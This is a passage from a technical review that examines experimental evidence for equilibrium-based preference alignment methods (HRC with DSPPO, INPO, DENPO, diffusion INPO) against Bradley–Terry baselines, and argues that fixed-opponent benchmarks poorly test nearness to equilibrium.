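In the first round the cyclic part has no weight, so the policy learns from the scalar reward alone. With the Gemma preference models, this policy scored 40.33% on AlpacaEval after that round, compared with 37.35% for Bradley–Terry and 39.72% for the full HRC score. Its 3-point lead over Bradley–Terry can't come from cycles in the feedback, because there were none. On Arena-Hard it scored 36.7%, compared with 32.9% for Bradley–Terry and 39.3% for the full HRC score. With the Llama preference models, Bradley–Terry scored slightly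 higher on Arena-Hard than the full HRC score and the reward alone, which were almost level.

Modelling cycles might still have helped indirectly. HRC learns the reward and the cyclic part together, so the cyclic part could absorb inconsistent labels that would otherwise distort the reward. A simpler possibility is that doubling the reward difference strengthens every preference, for example from 60% to 69%, which leads to larger policy updates.

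Huang and colleagues also varied λ with the Llama preference model. Negative values give the cyclic part more weight early on, and with λ = −1 the first round uses only that part. AlpacaEval scores after the third round were 38.66% for λ = −1, 40.62% for λ = 0 and 41.90% for λ = 1. They conclude that training should start with the transitive part and add the cyclic part gradually. The scores could also mean that the reward contains most of the useful information and the cyclic part should have little weight throughout. A run without the cyclic part in any of the three rounds would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report one.

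They prove that DSPPO's average policy approaches the equilibrium as the weights of both parts approach 1. After three rounds, the cyclic part still has less than half its full weight, so this result gives little assurance about the policies in the table.

DSPPO's advantage over SPPO on AlpacaEval also depends on the adjustment for length. Without it, the two HRC policies trained on Gemma feedback were nearly level (46.93% for DSPPO and 46.99% for SPPO), and with Llama feedback DSPPO was behind (44.79% to 46.30%). DSPPO's answers were shorter in both cases, which is a benefit if users want concise answers but has no obvious connection with cyclic preferences.

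Huang and colleagues also trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which had a win rate of 38.38% before this training. Bradley–Terry with SPPO raised the win rate to 48.79%, and HRC with DSPPO raised it to 52.20%. The test didn't include an HRC policy trained with SPPO, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4-point difference comes from the preference model and how much from the optimiser.

### Gains from feedback without cycles

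Nan and colleagues compared two equilibrium methods with one that assumes Bradley–Terry. The equilibrium methods were their direct ENPO (DENPO), the practical version of ENPO, and INPO, which ENPO was meant to improve. The Bradley–Terry method was exploratory preference optimization (XPO), a version of DPO that encourages the policy to try new responses. They used each method to train Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

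| Method | Inverse step size | AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 40.8 ± 0.6% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO | 0.0075 | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO | 0.0009 | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO | 0.0075 | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 44.3 ± 0.8% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
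| DENPO | 0.0009 | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

INPO beat XPO by 5 to 7 points, which is the best evidence here that an equilibrium method can beat a reward-based one. But all the feedback came from a scalar reward model, which can't produce cyclic preferences, so handling cycles can't explain the lead.

The way each method collects data is a more likely reason. INPO drew all its responses from the current policy, while XPO drew half of them from the reference policy, which had not improved since training began. Fresh responses also help when preferences are transitive, and this effect is hard to separate from that of searching for an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues note that IPO becomes a form of self-play that approximates the equilibrium when it uses fresh pairs from the current policy.

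Tuning also mattered more than the choice of method. Changing the step size moved INPO's AlpacaEval score by 23 points, enough to put it below the untrained model's. INPO scored slightly higher than DENPO at the default step size, and DENPO did better only with larger steps. Both methods did best at an end of the range Nan and colleagues tried, so better settings may lie outside it. Their main comparison gives only one setting for XPO.

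These step sizes are far larger than those in the theory. An inverse step size of 0.0075 means a step size of about 133, while the ENPO theorem's step size would be 0.005 with the same KL penalty. If the ten raters' policy started with equal probabilities and took exact INPO steps of size 133, it would produce C 99% of the time after one round and B almost all the time after two. One pass through the training data may stop well short of an exact step, which would prevent such jumps. But three rounds of this kind are better described as repeated improvement over the latest policy than as convergence to a mixture.

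Experiments with image generators support the same conclusion. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted INPO to diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, and used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. For each prompt, the model generated eight images, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The image with the best average rank became the chosen one, and the image with the worst became the rejected one.

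The combined preferences of five scorers can form a cycle, as those of the ten raters do. But averaging the scorers' ranks is a Borda count, which gives each image a single number and removes any cycle before training starts. The method still beat online DPO on all three sets of test prompts with both models. Its average win rate against the original model ranged from 72.6% to 78.9%, 1.5 to 5 points higher than online DPO's.

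We can see what caused the gain because one setting turns the method into online DPO. Online DPO keeps the new policy close to the original model, while the new method keeps it close to a mixture of the original model and the latest policy. This lets the new policy move further from the original over several rounds. An equal mixture gave the best overall results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is a useful finding about regularisation, but it would apply equally well to transitive preferences.

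Hu and colleagues also replaced INPO's squared loss with a logistic loss like DPO's, and report that the squared loss did substantially worse. They explain that the squared loss assumes labels vary as raters do, so if 60% of raters prefer A to B, B should be labeled the winner 40% of the time. In practice, a scorer always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner. Such labels would also change the equilibrium when preferences cycle, because they don't record the size of each majority.

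The same five scorers supplied the training labels and the test results, so the win rates measure how well training optimized for those scorers, and people might judge the images differently. The new method won on average, but on one set of prompts, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description, rated the original SDXL's images higher 54% of the time.

To isolate the effect of cycles, researchers could train one policy on HRC's full score and another on its reward alone, with equal tuning and fresh responses for both. They could compare the two policies on prompts where many human labels show a cycle and on prompts where they don't. If the full score helps because it handles cycles, its advantage should appear mainly on the prompts with cycles.

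### What a fixed opponent cannot show

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with the same set of answers, and Hu and colleagues compare every policy with the original image model. A policy can do very well on such a test and still be easy to beat. Suppose that a benchmark compares policies for the ten raters with D, the extra answer that everyone places immediately below C:

| Policy | Win rate against D | Win rate against A | Lowest win rate against any answer |
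|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Always B | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Equilibrium policy | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |

The benchmark would put "always C" far ahead of the equilibrium policy, although "always B" beats "always C". With A as the opponent, "always C" would still come first. The equilibrium policy is trained to hold up against its strongest rival, not to beat a particular weak one by the widest margin. A high score against a fixed opponent is therefore poor evidence that a policy is near the equilibrium.

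A low score is more informative than a high one. The judges preferred the answers of Huang and colleagues' best Llama policy in only 44.75% and 46.8% of comparisons. A policy that could give any response and had reached the unpenalised equilibrium under those judges' preferences would win at least half its comparisons against any opponent. A small model can't write every possible response, so at most it could be unbeaten among policies of similar ability.

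Whether a policy beats its opponent also depends on the judge. DENPO's best version beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 58.3% of the time according to GPT-4o mini, but only 47.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo, which may favour its own answers. Both judges still ranked that version first. Huang and colleagues found that three OpenAI judges ranked three methods in the same order, and one human annotator agreed with GPT-4o mini on 88% of 500 pairs. These checks make it less likely that the rankings reflect one judge's quirks, but every judge compared the policies with the same opponent. AI judges sometimes give cyclic verdicts, so a different opponent could change the rankings.

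A round-robin tournament, in which every trained policy meets every other, would reveal any cycles among them. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, PaLM 2 compared the policies this way. But the usual summary of a tournament, the average win rate, is again the Borda score. If "always A", "always B", "always C" and the equilibrium policy all met, "always C" would have the highest average against the others, at 53%. The relevant measure for the equilibrium is each policy's lowest win rate against any single rival, and a tournament can measure this only for the rivals included.

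A trained challenger would be a stronger test:

1. Researchers freeze the policy they want to test.
2. They train a new policy whose only aim is to beat it. Since the opponent no longer changes, each response's win rate against it can serve as an ordinary reward.
3. Raters who played no part in the training compare the two policies. Otherwise the challenger might win by exploiting errors in the preference model.

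The challenger's win rate is an estimate of how badly a rival can beat the policy. Without a KL penalty, subtracting one half from this win rate and doubling the result gives an estimate of what Cai and colleagues call the duality gap, the same gap that shrinks in the guarantees for SPO and SPPO.

If a challenger beats a policy, the policy is beatable, but a challenger that fails might have missed a good response that it rarely generates. A fair test would therefore give the same training budget to challengers of a reward-trained policy and of an equilibrium-trained one. The main results of Huang and colleagues, Nan and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues include no such test, although it would measure the property equilibrium methods are designed to provide.

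### Use in practice

*Voting with the Graph* reports that the developers of Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 already train on pairwise verdicts from AI judges. Whether such training moves towards an equilibrium depends on how developers use the verdicts. If they reward each response for its average result against other fresh responses from the same policy, the update is a step of self-play, even if they call it RLHF. If they fit a scalar reward to the verdicts, or always compare responses with the same stored answers, the policy maximises a single score.

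Scalar rewards have practical advantages. They take less computation than a pairwise model, and developers can use the scores to select training data. When Nan and colleagues trained models with INPO and XPO, they kept only the 70% of pairs with the largest differences in reward. Scalar scorers are convenient enough that Nan's group and Hu's group both relied on them for feedback, although both motivate their methods by noting that human preferences can be intransitive.

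These reasons count less against HRC, which avoids the extra computation and includes an ordinary reward that developers can use separately. But the evidence for HRC comes from training models with 8 or 9 billion parameters for three rounds. To test whether the cyclic part is worth having, a developer could set its weight to zero and train again.
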